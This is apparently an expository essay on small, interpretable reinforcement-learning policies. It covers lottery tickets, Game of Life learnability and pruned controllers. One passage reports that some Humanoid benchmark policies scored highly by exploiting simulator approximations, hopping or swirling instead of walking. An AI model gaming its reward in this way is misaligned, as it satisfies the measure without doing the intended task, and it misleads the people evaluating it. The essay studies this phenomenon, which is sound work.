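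The proof first extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds lines through the goal. These lines divide a two-dimensional maze into rectangles, each either completely free or blocked. Mansour and colleagues call the points where lines cross *corners*. Inside a free rectangle, every route between two points that doesn't double back has the same length, so an agent can pass through a suitable corner without making extra moves. They prove that some shortest route always leaves the starting rectangle at one of its corners and then travels from corner to corner. A standard shortest-path program can therefore calculate the distance from every corner to the goal in advance.

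The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines in each direction, which is where the logarithm comes from. Then it compares the rectangle's corners, of which there are at most $2^d$. Suppose the agent is at (5, 4). The corner at (3, 6) is 4 moves away and has a stored distance of 14 to the goal, for a total of 18. The corner at (8, 6) is 5 moves away and has a stored distance of 11, for a total of 16, so the agent heads there.

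With 1,000 obstacles in two dimensions, finding the rectangle takes about 22 tests and choosing the corner takes three more. Anyone who can add could work out the agent's next move. A whole episode is also fairly easy to simulate, because the agent keeps going in one direction until it reaches a line, and the next instruction follows without going through the tree again.

But a shallow tree can still be hard to understand. This example has up to 2,001 lines in each direction, and therefore about 4 million corners, each with its own stored distance. Thompson's chess table had about as many entries, and nobody could read through all of those either. The stored distances also omit the reasoning behind them. Someone can check that 16 is less than 18, but they would have to solve the maze to see why the second corner is 11 moves from the goal.

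The experiment by Slack and colleagues showed that weighted sums are also harder for people than they look on paper. The number of final comparisons grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, the tree may need 1,023 comparisons, each involving distances in ten directions.

The proof therefore shows that a shallow policy can be optimal in these mazes, which is weaker than showing that a readable policy can be. It doesn't conflict with the 4% loss in the slippery maze, because there each test could use only one coordinate and the robot could slip sideways. Mansour and colleagues allow only one kind of noise, in which a move sometimes fails and the agent stays where it is. They leave other kinds of noise and tasks other than mazes as open problems.

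### Tiny controllers and their inputs

Outside mazes and board games, the optimum usually can't be calculated, so the evidence comes from small controllers that work well. A successful controller proves only that its size is sufficient for the inputs it received, and those inputs can hide a lot of complexity.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies for six simulated robots, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Researchers generally used neural networks for these robots, although an earlier group had also had success with linear policies. The training method was simple: change all the weights slightly at random, try the change in both directions, and move toward whichever earned more reward. On Humanoid, the hardest of the six, the best linear policies earned more than 11,500, the highest return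 anyone had reported at the time. (Standing still for a whole episode earns about 5,000.)

Linear policies did worse on HalfCheetah, where they scored 5,024 after 10 million steps, compared with about 11,500 for a leading method that trains neural networks. A better linear policy may or may not exist, since the search could have missed it. On Humanoid, for example, Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy until they rescaled each input using its average and typical variation. Apart from adding a constant to each motor command, this rescaling doesn't change which behaviours a linear policy can represent.

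The simulator gave these policies exact measurements of the robot's body, such as joint angles and velocities, so the policies didn't have to handle perception. A real robot would have to estimate some of these measurements from noisy sensors. Linear policies can also be large: one for Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and 17 motors, has 6,392 weights. At ten seconds per weight, a person would need about 18 hours to work out one action.

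High returns on these tasks may also be a poor measure of walking ability. Some of the Humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that these benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. If so, the success of linear policies is weaker evidence about what a real walking robot needs.

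When the input is an image, something has to turn pixels into useful quantities. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) used a separate program for this so that they could see how small the rest of the policy could be. The program builds a dictionary of image fragments during training. To describe a new screen, it finds the fragment that matches best, subtracts it from the image, and repeats the process on what remains until little is left. The result is a list of ones and zeros that records which fragments it used. In the game Qbert, the first fragment was the opening screen, and later ones showed lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy.

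The policy has one neuron for each available action, so between 6 and 18 depending on the game. Each neuron receives the whole list, a constant, and the previous outputs of all the neurons. With six actions and a dictionary of 40 fragments, this makes $6 \times (40 + 6 + 1) = 282$ weights. The largest networks had about 3,000. Each fragment is an image of 70 by 80 pixels, so a dictionary of 40 contains 224,000 numbers, about 800 times as many as the 282-weight policy. Cuccu and colleagues argue that the dictionary is too simple to contribute to the decisions, which is plausible. But a person who wants to simulate the policy from the screen still has to do the matching and remember the neurons' previous outputs.

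Results varied widely between games. The tiny networks scored 4,600 in Phoenix, while two methods that evolve much larger networks scored 4,041 and 1,762. In Demon Attack the tiny networks scored only 325, compared with 1,167 and 3,590. The low scores don't show that six neurons are too few, because Cuccu and colleagues stopped every game after 200 actions to save computing time, which lowered the scores in most games. They also suspect that some games need a larger dictionary and that others have dynamics that are hard for such small networks to learn.

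The best-known tiny controller is a network of 19 neurons and 253 connections that Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained to keep a car in its lane (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 2020). They report that it was more robust than networks orders of magnitude larger. One competitor, a standard type of network with memory, did best on recorded data but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed its input.

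The 19 neurons receive 32 features that a convolutional network calculates from the camera image. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, nearly all of them outside the 19-neuron controller. As in the Ms. Pacman tree, the features have no names, so someone could follow all 253 connections without knowing what the car is reacting to. The neurons also have internal states that change over time, so working out one command requires knowing what came before it.

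Later work suggests that 19 neurons are still too many to understand by looking at them. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) uses decision trees to describe when individual neurons in this kind of controller respond. One neuron provided finer control when the car was right of the lane's centre. This description is useful, but it came from a second model and from measurements of the car's position and heading, which the controller never receives.

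The design of the small controller may also matter less than the attention it has received suggests. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) replaced the memory component of existing lane-keeping networks with several alternatives. On a simulated racing task, all the versions chose the correct steering action about 80% of the time, and the best reached 80.72%. This would be expected if the image-processing layers largely determined accuracy, though the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

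## Why training can miss a small solution that exists

Training can miss a small policy that works perfectly, as happened with the one-test tree for cart-pole. Similarly, neural network training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it can get stuck far from a solution that the network could represent. Small networks seem to get stuck more often than large ones. The best-known explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a large network contains more small subnetworks, so at least one is more likely to start with weights that train well.

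### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*Pruning* means removing weights from a network, usually those closest to zero. Researchers had long known that they could prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. The usual explanation for not training the small network from the start was that it is hard to train. With the same connections and new random weights, it tended to end up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the small network can train well if every remaining weight starts from the value it had before the large network was trained.

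Suppose $\theta_0$ is the list of the large network's random starting weights, and $m$ is a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that records which weights to keep. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written $m \odot \theta_0$, gives the starting point of a smaller network. The hypothesis is that some mask with few ones exists for which this smaller network, trained alone, reaches at least the accuracy of the full network in at most the same number of training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a *winning ticket*. They look for one by *iterative magnitude pruning*:

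1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough.

After $n$ rounds, about $0.8^n$ of the weights are left, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Each round requires a full training run, so finding a small ticket takes far more compute than training the original network.

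Frankle and Carbin tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network did. With 3.6% left, it still matched the full network in training speed and accuracy. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21% of the weights left. The winning tickets, which kept their original starting weights, didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left. The starting values therefore mattered as well as the choice of connections.

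Frankle and Carbin confirmed another group's finding that a deep image classifier can lose 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. The original values made a difference only when they pruned more than that. On deeper networks, the procedure also failed at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. It worked only when they lowered the rate or raised it gradually at the start.

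Even the smallest of these tickets are far too large to simulate by hand. With 3.6% of its weights left, the digit network still has about 9,600, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than a day.

### Why more weights might help

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that large networks train well because training finds and optimizes a subnetwork with good starting weights, and a larger network contains more candidates. They described this conjecture as untested, and it doesn't follow from the existence of winning tickets. Iterative magnitude pruning identifies a ticket only after the full network has been trained, and the full network might have learned in some other way that happened to leave a trainable subnetwork behind.

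A more direct test is to vary the size of the network and count how often training succeeds. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) discusses a task simple enough that the answer can be calculated. Points are scattered around four centres on a sheet of paper, at the right, left, top and bottom. Points near the right and left centres belong to class A, and those near the top and bottom belong to class B, so no straight line separates the classes. The full task adds many other dimensions that contain only noise.

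The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit points in some direction, outputs zero for inputs on the opposite side, and has an output weight that counts its response toward A or B. A perfect solution needs a unit pointing at each of the four centres, so the smallest network that can solve the task has four hidden units.

In an idealised version of the task, the starting weights decide where each unit ends up. A unit that counts toward A moves to the right or left centre, and a unit that counts toward B moves to the top or bottom centre, in each case whichever of the two is closer to its starting weights. Each unit is therefore equally likely to end up at any of the four centres.

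Suppose two units start on the right, one at the top and one at the bottom. After training, every unit outputs zero for points on the left, so the network gives all of those points the same output. More training doesn't help, because a small change in the units' weights still leaves them at zero there. The network has enough units for the task, but one of them is redundant.

There are $4^4 = 256$ equally likely ways for four units to start, and $4! = 24$ of them cover all four centres, so training succeeds 9.4% of the time. With $K$ units, the chance is

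$$P(K) = 1 - 4\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K + 6\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K - 4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^K$$

The second term subtracts the chance of missing each centre, and the other two correct for counting some cases more than once.

| Hidden units | Chance of covering all four centres |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 16 | 96% |

Restarting the small network also raises the odds, but less efficiently. Sixteen separate attempts with four units each, or 64 units in total, would give about the same chance of at least one success as a single network with ten units. The larger network does better because a well-placed unit can combine with any of the others, whereas a small network needs all four units to be well placed in the same attempt. But a successful restart produces the four-unit network that someone who wants to simulate it needs, while the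 ten-unit network would still need six units removed.

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) proves an equivalent formula. The proof assumes that the number of dimensions goes to infinity, the noise then shrinks to zero, every training step uses a new example, and the units have no adjustable constants. In simulations with 500 dimensions and four units, the success rate matched the predicted 9.4%.

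Sarao Mannelli and colleagues relaxed these assumptions by adding noise and adjustable constants, and still found that larger networks did better on average. A little noise helped some networks escape from a bad start, but a lot of noise made networks of every size fail. The order of the examples also mattered. In one experiment, three of the four units started in the right place, and the fourth reached the uncovered centre from a wider range of starting angles when clear examples came before noisy ones than when the same examples came in random order. This advantage vanished in networks with enough extra units, so better training and more units can partly substitute for each other.

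*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off between size and data. In its task, $k$ of $n$ switches control a light bulb, and flipping any one of those $k$ always changes whether the bulb is on. The network is trained on random switch settings and must learn which switches matter. Some neurons start, by chance, with weights that let them detect the relevant switches from fewer examples, and a wide network is more likely to contain one. In experiments with 50 runs per configuration, wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets.

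Edelman and colleagues also proved a limit on what training can do with too few resources. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and assuming the worst about errors in the training signal, a success rate of $\delta$ on every such task requires

$$r \times T \times m \gtrsim \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $m$ the number of examples. With 3 relevant switches out of 50, there are 19,600 combinations to tell apart. A small network can make up for its size with more data, more steps or more restarts, since each restart can afford a lower success rate. This is good support for the idea that size provides more candidates, although it comes from an artificial task chosen because it is hard to learn gradually.

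### Learning the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained small networks to predict the board one or more steps ahead. The task is useful because they knew in advance that a small network could do it perfectly.

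Their hand-made solution is short enough to check. Let $N$ be the number of live neighbours, and let $C$ be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. Two units look at the cell and its neighbours:

$$a = \max(0,\; N + 0.1C - 3) \qquad b = \max(0,\; N + C - 2)$$

The next layer calculates $\max(0,\; b - 10a)$, which is 1 if the cell should be alive and 0 otherwise. For example, a live cell with three live neighbours gives $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, so the result is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the cell survives. With four live neighbours, $a = 1.1$ and $b = 3$, so $b - 10a$ is negative and the cell dies. A last layer turns the result into a probability. The network has 25 weights and applies the same ones to every cell.

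Springer and Kenyon then gave networks of this shape random starting weights and trained each on a million random boards. A network counted as successful only if it learned the rule perfectly. They stacked copies of the one-step design to predict several steps. They also tried wider versions, multiplying the number of units in each hidden layer. They trained 64 networks for each combination of steps and width they tested.

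| Steps ahead | Weights in the minimal network | Minimal networks that learned the rule | Width needed for more than 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 of 64 | 3 times the minimum |
| 2 | 48 | None | 4 times the minimum |
| 3 to 5 | 71 to 117 | None | More than 24 times the minimum |

The number of weights grows faster than the width, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Tripling the width of the one-step network raises its weights from 25 to 85, and quadrupling the width of the two-step network raises its weights from 48 to 453. However, wide networks did better at predicting four steps than three, so difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of steps. Springer and Kenyon had no firm explanation for this.

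To test how much the starting weights mattered, Springer and Kenyon next took those of one successful minimal network, flipped the sign of a single randomly chosen weight, and trained the network again. About 20% of these retrainings failed. The success rate fell below half only after four to six flips. They read this as evidence that small networks are very sensitive to their starting weights, which is fair, but good starts also seem to lie close together. A start one flip away from a successful one worked about 80% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random start.

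Starting close to the solution did not guarantee that training would find it. After one sign in the trained network was flipped, resumed training failed about 90% of the time.

The success rate also depended on the training data. When each cell on the training boards had a 0.35 probability of being alive, 14% of minimal one-step networks succeeded, about three times the rate with boards of mixed density. The success rate was much lower at 0.3 and 0.4, so the improvement at 0.35 would be easy to miss.

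### What restarts would cost

Someone who wants the 25-weight network could keep restarting until one run works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

With $p = 3/64$, this gives 63 attempts, or 63 million training boards. Three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, so the number of attempts needed could be anywhere from about 20 to 300. With the better training boards, 20 attempts would probably be enough. In either case, restarting is practical for a network this small, and it doesn't add any weights.

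The calculation can't be done for two steps because no minimal network succeeded, so the success rate could be a few percent or zero. If both halves of the network need to start well, and their chances of doing so are independent, the success rate would be $(3/64)^2$, or about 0.2%, and a 95% chance of success would take roughly 1,360 attempts. For five steps, the same assumption gives 13 million attempts. These figures may be too low, since the first half has to learn from a training signal that passes through a second half that doesn't work yet.

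Restarting training is a reasonable way to find very small solutions, but the number of restarts needed can grow exponentially with the number of parts that have to start well. Adding width helps because the parts no longer all have to start well in the same attempt.

### A better-fitting building block

The strongest challenge to this explanation comes from changing the function the units use without widening the network. Springer and Kenyon's units use *ReLU*, the function $\max(0, x)$, which never decreases as its input grows. But the output of the rule they were learning rises and then falls as the number of live neighbours grows, because a cell dies with too few or too many. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) trained the minimal one-step network with ten different functions.

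| Function in the hidden layers | Numbers that training sets | Runs that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic with learned coefficients | 29 or 34 | 128 of 128 |
| ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| The same function, with all weights trained | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| Square | 25 | 94% of 16 |
| SiLU, a smooth curve that dips below zero before rising | 25 | 94% of 16 |
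| ReLU with a fixed slope of 0.25 for negative inputs | 25 | 59% of 128 |
| Absolute value | 25 | 50% of 16 |
| ReLU | 25 | None of 16 |

The network in which training sets only 23 numbers is no smaller for a person simulating it, who still has to use the five weights left at their random starting values. The failure of all 16 ReLU networks is consistent with the earlier study, since at a success rate of 3 in 64, all 16 runs would fail almost half the time.

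Ahmed and Davis argue that researchers should match the model to the task before they reach for a larger network. Their results clearly support this advice. They are weaker evidence against the idea that small networks need spare capacity, because a better-fitting function also makes the smallest possible solution smaller. With a squaring unit, one calculation is enough:

$$\left(N + \tfrac{1}{2}C - 3\right)^2$$

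The result is at most 0.25 if the cell should be alive and at least 1 if it should be dead. ReLU networks of this kind need two units to process the neighbourhood, while a network of squaring units needs only one. The "minimal" network that Ahmed and Davis trained with squares therefore had a spare unit. So did their networks with learned quadratic, absolute value and SiLU activations, all of which can fall and then rise. These networks were over-parameterised for their activation functions, so their high success rates don't show that training reliably finds the smallest solution.

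The cleanest comparison is the version of ReLU with a fixed slope of 0.25 for negative inputs. Like ordinary ReLU, it never falls as its input increases, so the network still needs both units. Yet it learned the rule in 59% of runs, and at that rate four attempts give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. One likely reason is that the slope gives units some training signal for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for those inputs and gets no signal from them, which also trapped the units in the task with four centres.

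The two Game of Life studies also used different training boards, edge rules and stopping rules. Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, so their work doesn't show whether better functions would help the minimal two-step network train successfully. Their results also depended on the data. The learned quadratic succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities but in only 81% at a density of 0.3, and every function they tested failed on boards where 95% of cells started alive.

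### What a winning ticket preserves

Resetting a pruned network to its starting values usually doesn't work for deeper networks, so researchers now commonly *rewind* the surviving weights to values saved shortly after training began. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, used values from about seven and a half passes through the training data for a 20-layer image classifier. A rewound network has already benefited from the full network's early training, so its success can't be attributed to its random starting values alone.

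Rewinding took 3,058 passes through the data to find a ticket with 1.44% of the classifier's weights, which reached 80.9% accuracy. Arora and Teuscher's method, which freezes the weights and searches for the whole mask at once, reached 80.3% with 320 passes. Three methods that need less computation and score each weight separately reached only 63% to 70%. Earlier work had found that such methods do about as well when their masks are shuffled within each layer, which suggests that they determine how many weights each layer needs but not which ones. At this size, none of these networks is a winning ticket in the original sense, since a similar unpruned network in Frankle and Carbin's experiments reached 90.5%.

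In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) asked what it is about a ticket that makes it trainable. They used networks small enough to see what each neuron detects. The task was to decide whether at least one of several groups of four inputs was fully switched on. They compared four ways of building the first layer:

| First layer | Active weights | Accuracy |
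|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all connections | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random half of the connections | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, winning ticket | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, all connections | 512 | 77.1% |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons closed almost half of the gap between the small network and the large one. Using a trained large network to help choose the connections closed most of the rest. This fits the idea that size provides more candidates, but it also shows that selection matters, because the network with randomly chosen connections had just as many neurons and did worse.

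Bebchuk and Shavit then looked at the tickets before retraining. A neuron detects a group of inputs through a pattern of positive and negative signs. Of the places where a ticket eventually formed a correct pattern, 69% started with at most one sign wrong, compared with 55% for the random half. But the patterns did not always form in the same neurons as in the large network. If a neuron was already involved in detecting several groups, training often moved a pattern to a neuron that detected fewer. They conclude that the ticket preserves a set of compatible near-solutions rather than a fixed circuit.

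This seems to conflict with Frankle and Carbin's finding that the weights in a winning ticket move further during training than other weights. Both findings can be true if training mainly makes the useful weights larger, because a pattern can have the right signs long before its weights have the right size. This is a guess, since the two studies used very different networks. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their explanation to small networks that compute logical formulas.

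### Proofs about large random networks

A stronger version of the hypothesis involves no training. As *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) recounts, several groups found that pruning alone can turn a large random network into one that performs well. Theorists then proved that this is possible for essentially any target if the random network is large enough.

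*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the random network has to be. Suppose the target network contains a weight of 0.37, and the random network has numbers between −1 and 1 to approximate it with. Picking the single closest number gives an error of about $\epsilon$ only if there are around $1/\epsilon$ numbers to choose from. But the random network can also add several numbers together. Twenty numbers have about a million subsets, so one of the sums is likely to be very close to 0.37. The amount of numbers needed therefore grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

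Pensia and colleagues apply this to every weight and prove that a random network can be pruned to imitate any target network of width $d$ and depth $l$ if it is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor of about $\log(dl)$. An earlier proof required a factor of about $d^4l^2$. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the argument to attention, which language models use to combine information from different words.

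These proofs explain little about why small networks are hard to train, because they show that a good subnetwork exists but not that ordinary training finds it. Finding the best subset of numbers is NP-hard in general. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such subnetworks as settled and efficient extraction as the open problem. The subnetworks are also too large to suit a human reader. In the construction by Pensia and colleagues, a sum of several random weights replaces each weight of the target network, so the pruned network takes more arithmetic than the small network it imitates.

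### From classifiers to controllers

None of these experiments or proofs is about training a controller. The trained networks had a fixed source of correct answers, such as the right label for an image or the next board in the Game of Life. Behavioural cloning is similar, because an expert supplies the right action for each recorded state. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such answers, and its actions determine which states it sees, so a bad start could do more damage. For instance, a cart-pole policy that always pushes left gathers no experience of balancing.

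In the Game of Life experiments, changing only the density of the boards tripled the success rate of the smallest networks. An agent's data change throughout training, so this result gives some reason to worry that training could miss a small policy that exists. Random exploration might help, though, just as a little noise helped some badly initialized networks succeed in the task with four centres. We can't tell from these studies which effect is stronger. Experiments with pruned policies and with a single-neuron actor provide more direct evidence.

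A controller can also be useful without being perfect. Springer and Kenyon counted a network as a failure unless it learned the rule perfectly, but the depth-two tree for the slippery maze needed only 4% more steps than the best policy, even though it gave bad directions in some squares. Training may therefore produce a useful small controller more often than 3 times in 64, even if it rarely finds the best policy of that size.

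Restarting training also takes longer in control tasks. Mania and colleagues reported a return for HalfCheetah after 10 million simulated steps. If training a small policy for that robot succeeded as rarely as training the 25-weight Game of Life network, it would take about 63 runs of that length, or 630 million steps, to have a 95% chance of finding a good one. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot.

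## Pruned and sparse policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data change as the agent's behaviour changes, so the winning tickets found in supervised learning might not have existed there. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) ran the first search for them in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*. They used nine Atari games and three control tasks (cart-pole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum up past a line). They ran 20 rounds of Frankle and Carbin's cycle of training, pruning 20% of the remaining weights and resetting the others, which left about 1.2% of the original weights.

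Two choices made tickets easier to find. A ticket only had to beat a random network of the same size, whereas Frankle and Carbin required it to match the full network. The surviving weights were also rewound to their values from early in training.

Tickets beat random networks on all three control tasks, but the Atari results varied. Tickets did much better than random networks in Assault, Seaquest and Berzerk, and slightly better in Breakout and Centipede. In Krull both did well even after 20 rounds of pruning, with no difference between them. In Kangaroo the full network failed to learn with the settings that Yu and colleagues used for every game, yet its tickets learned a little. They ran the procedure only three times per game and the results were noisy, so the small differences are weak evidence.

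The random networks also show that the required size depends heavily on the task, so a standard network can be barely large enough for one game and far too large for another. They got worse almost as soon as pruning began in Breakout and Space Invaders, but improved during the early rounds in Berzerk, Centipede and Krull.

### Cloning an expert and learning by trial

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why tickets did better, which Yu and colleagues had not done. They also compared agents that learned by trial and error with agents that cloned an expert. In cloning, a trained expert network performed the task, and a student learned to give each action the same probability as the expert. The student never had to explore, and its data came from a policy that didn't change. Both kinds of agent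 went through the same pruning rounds on cart-pole, Acrobot and four simulated robot tasks, with 10 or 15 runs each.

On every task, the agents that learned by trial and error began to lose return after fewer rounds of pruning. Pruning the critic as well as the actor could explain part of this gap on the robot tasks, but the gap remained on cart-pole and Acrobot, where pruning removed weights only from the actor.

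Comparing behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning in equally sparse networks helps separate what a small network can represent from what training can find. If a cloned network with few weights performs well, a network of that size can represent good behaviour. If an agent with equally few weights performs badly after learning by trial and error, the cause must be either the training or pruning that kept the wrong weights for that agent.

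Pruning may keep the wrong weights because it selects them by their size at the end of training. The agent may have needed some of the near-zero weights earlier, while it was exploring. But agents that learn by trial and error also face shifting data and a less reliable training signal, and Vischer and colleagues did not separate these causes.

### Connections or starting weights

After each round of pruning, Vischer and colleagues compared the ticket with three altered versions to find out whether the ticket's mask or its starting weights mattered more.

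| Version | Connections | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Those that survived pruning | Original values |
| Shuffled weights | Those that survived pruning | Original values, shuffled within each layer |
| Shuffled mask and weights | Same number per layer, in random places | Original values, shuffled within each layer |
| Random network | Random, with no fixed number per layer | New random values |

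For most fully connected networks, shuffling the weights made little difference, whether the agents cloned an expert or learned by trial and error. When the connections were shuffled too, performance fell after much less pruning. Among cloned agents, the random networks did worst, so part of the ticket's advantage comes from how many connections each layer keeps. In convolutional networks, which process images, the starting weights mattered more.

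Lucky starting weights do not easily explain this result. Frankle and Carbin's digit classifiers did worse when their starting weights were redrawn, but shuffling the weights of these control policies had little effect. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because shuffling keeps the same set of values in each layer while redrawing replaces them. Still, the smaller control networks benefited from pruning mostly through its choice of connections.

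### Larger networks did not yield better tickets

If large networks train well because they contain more candidate subnetworks, pruning a larger network to a given number of weights should give a better subnetwork than pruning a smaller network to the same number.

Vischer and colleagues tested whether wider networks contain better tickets. For cloning on cart-pole, they used networks with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 neurons each, which have about 17,000 and 67,000 weights. The larger network contains more than $10^{290}$ times as many possible subnetworks with 500 weights, but its tickets were no better than the smaller network's at any given number of remaining weights. The same was true on other tasks and for agents that learned by trial and error. In the cloning experiments, the smaller networks kept performing well with fewer weights left than the larger ones needed.

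Vischer and colleagues suspect that the larger network may contain better tickets that the pruning method doesn't find. A common way of choosing starting weights makes them smaller in layers with many inputs, so pruning the smallest weights removes more from those layers, whether or not the weights are useful. Widening the network changes the balance between layers and can make this bias worse.

Even the smaller network may also have contained enough candidates. In the task with four centres, going from 4 to 16 hidden units raised the chance of success from 9% to 96%, so further units could add at most 4 percentage points. A network with 128 neurons per layer is already very large for cart-pole. The experiment counts against the idea that a bigger network is always a better source of small ones, but it doesn't show that spare capacity is useless for the smallest networks.

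### What pruning reveals about the inputs

Pruning sometimes removed every connection from an input, so that input no longer affected the policy. On cart-pole, it cut off the cart's position and velocity and kept the pole's angle and angular velocity, which are the two inputs in the hand-written rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$. Vischer and colleagues then successfully trained new agents on those two inputs alone.

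They explain this by noting that the laws of motion are the same whether the cart is still or moving at a steady speed, so its position and velocity add no information about the pole. This explains how the agent can balance the pole, but not how it stays on the track, which does depend on position. Presumably an agent that balances well doesn't drift far enough within an episode to leave the track.

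On Acrobot, pruning removed all four inputs for the links' angles and kept only the two for their angular velocities. In the version of Walker2D that Vischer and colleagues used, 11 of the 22 inputs were enough for full performance, and Ant, a four-legged robot, needed 22 of 28. The agents reached this performance with about 10% of their weights left.

In games, the inputs left after pruning often had a clear meaning. In a simplified Space Invaders, pruning kept information about enemy bullets only where they could hit the player at the next step. In a maze with patrolling enemies, it removed the inputs for squares the enemies could never reach. A full network trained on only the remaining maze inputs learned as quickly as one trained on all the inputs.

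Knowing which inputs a policy ignores helps people understand it without simulating the network. Someone who knows that a walking policy ignores half its sensors can rule out many explanations of its behaviour and predict that a fault in one of the ignored sensors won't affect it. Ignoring an input can also be a flaw, as with the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

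However, pruning may remove an input that the task needs. Vischer and colleagues identified the unnecessary inputs reliably only after they had chosen a suitable scale for the starting weights, for example by making the first layer's weights ten times smaller. When they made the weights even smaller, pruning removed too much. Retraining on the surviving inputs is the better test, but it shows only that those inputs are sufficient, and another set might work equally well.

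### Letting the connections change

Iterative pruning requires training a full network many times. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *RLx2*, instead kept the actor and the critic sparse from beginning to end and moved the connections around during training. For the moves they used an existing method called RigL:

1. Start with random connections and train as usual.
2. Every 10,000 steps, remove the connections in each layer whose weights are closest to zero.
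3. Add the same number of new connections in the places where a change in weight would affect the training error most.
4. Continue training, and replace a smaller share of the connections each time.

The share of connections replaced starts at a half and falls to zero along a cosine curve. A layer with 3,000 connections would replace 1,500 of them at first and 750 halfway through training.

This was not enough for very sparse agents. Tan and colleagues found that a sparse critic gives unreliable estimates, which both mislead the actor and cause the method to add connections in the wrong places. They therefore changed how the critic learns. The usual training target is one reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. Theirs uses three rewards before it relies on an estimate:

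$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 Q(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3})$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. Tan and colleagues point out that the longer target multiplies the critic's error by $\gamma^3$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reduces the error by only 2%, so it can't be the whole reason the change helps. A more likely reason is that errors pass back through fewer estimates, because each estimate learns from one further ahead.

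The longer targets have a drawback because the agent learns from stored experience, in which older versions of its policy chose the actions. Tan and colleagues therefore switched to three-step targets only after 300,000 steps. They also deleted the oldest experience whenever the current policy would act too differently from the one that produced it.

They tested the method on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The table gives average returns as a percentage of the full network's return, for one of the two learning algorithms they used. All the networks in the table have the same number of weights, between 4% and 13% of the original total.

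| Network | Usual critic training | Improved critic training |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 57% | 70% |
| Sparse, fixed random connections | 59% | 84% |
| Sparse, new connections added at random | 65% | 90% |
| Sparse, new connections added by RigL | 71% | 99.7% |

Improving the critic's training helped every kind of network, adding 25 points for the network with fixed random connections. Letting the connections change added as many as 16 more. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because Tan and colleagues set the sparsity for each robot to the highest level at which that method stayed within 3% of the dense network's performance.

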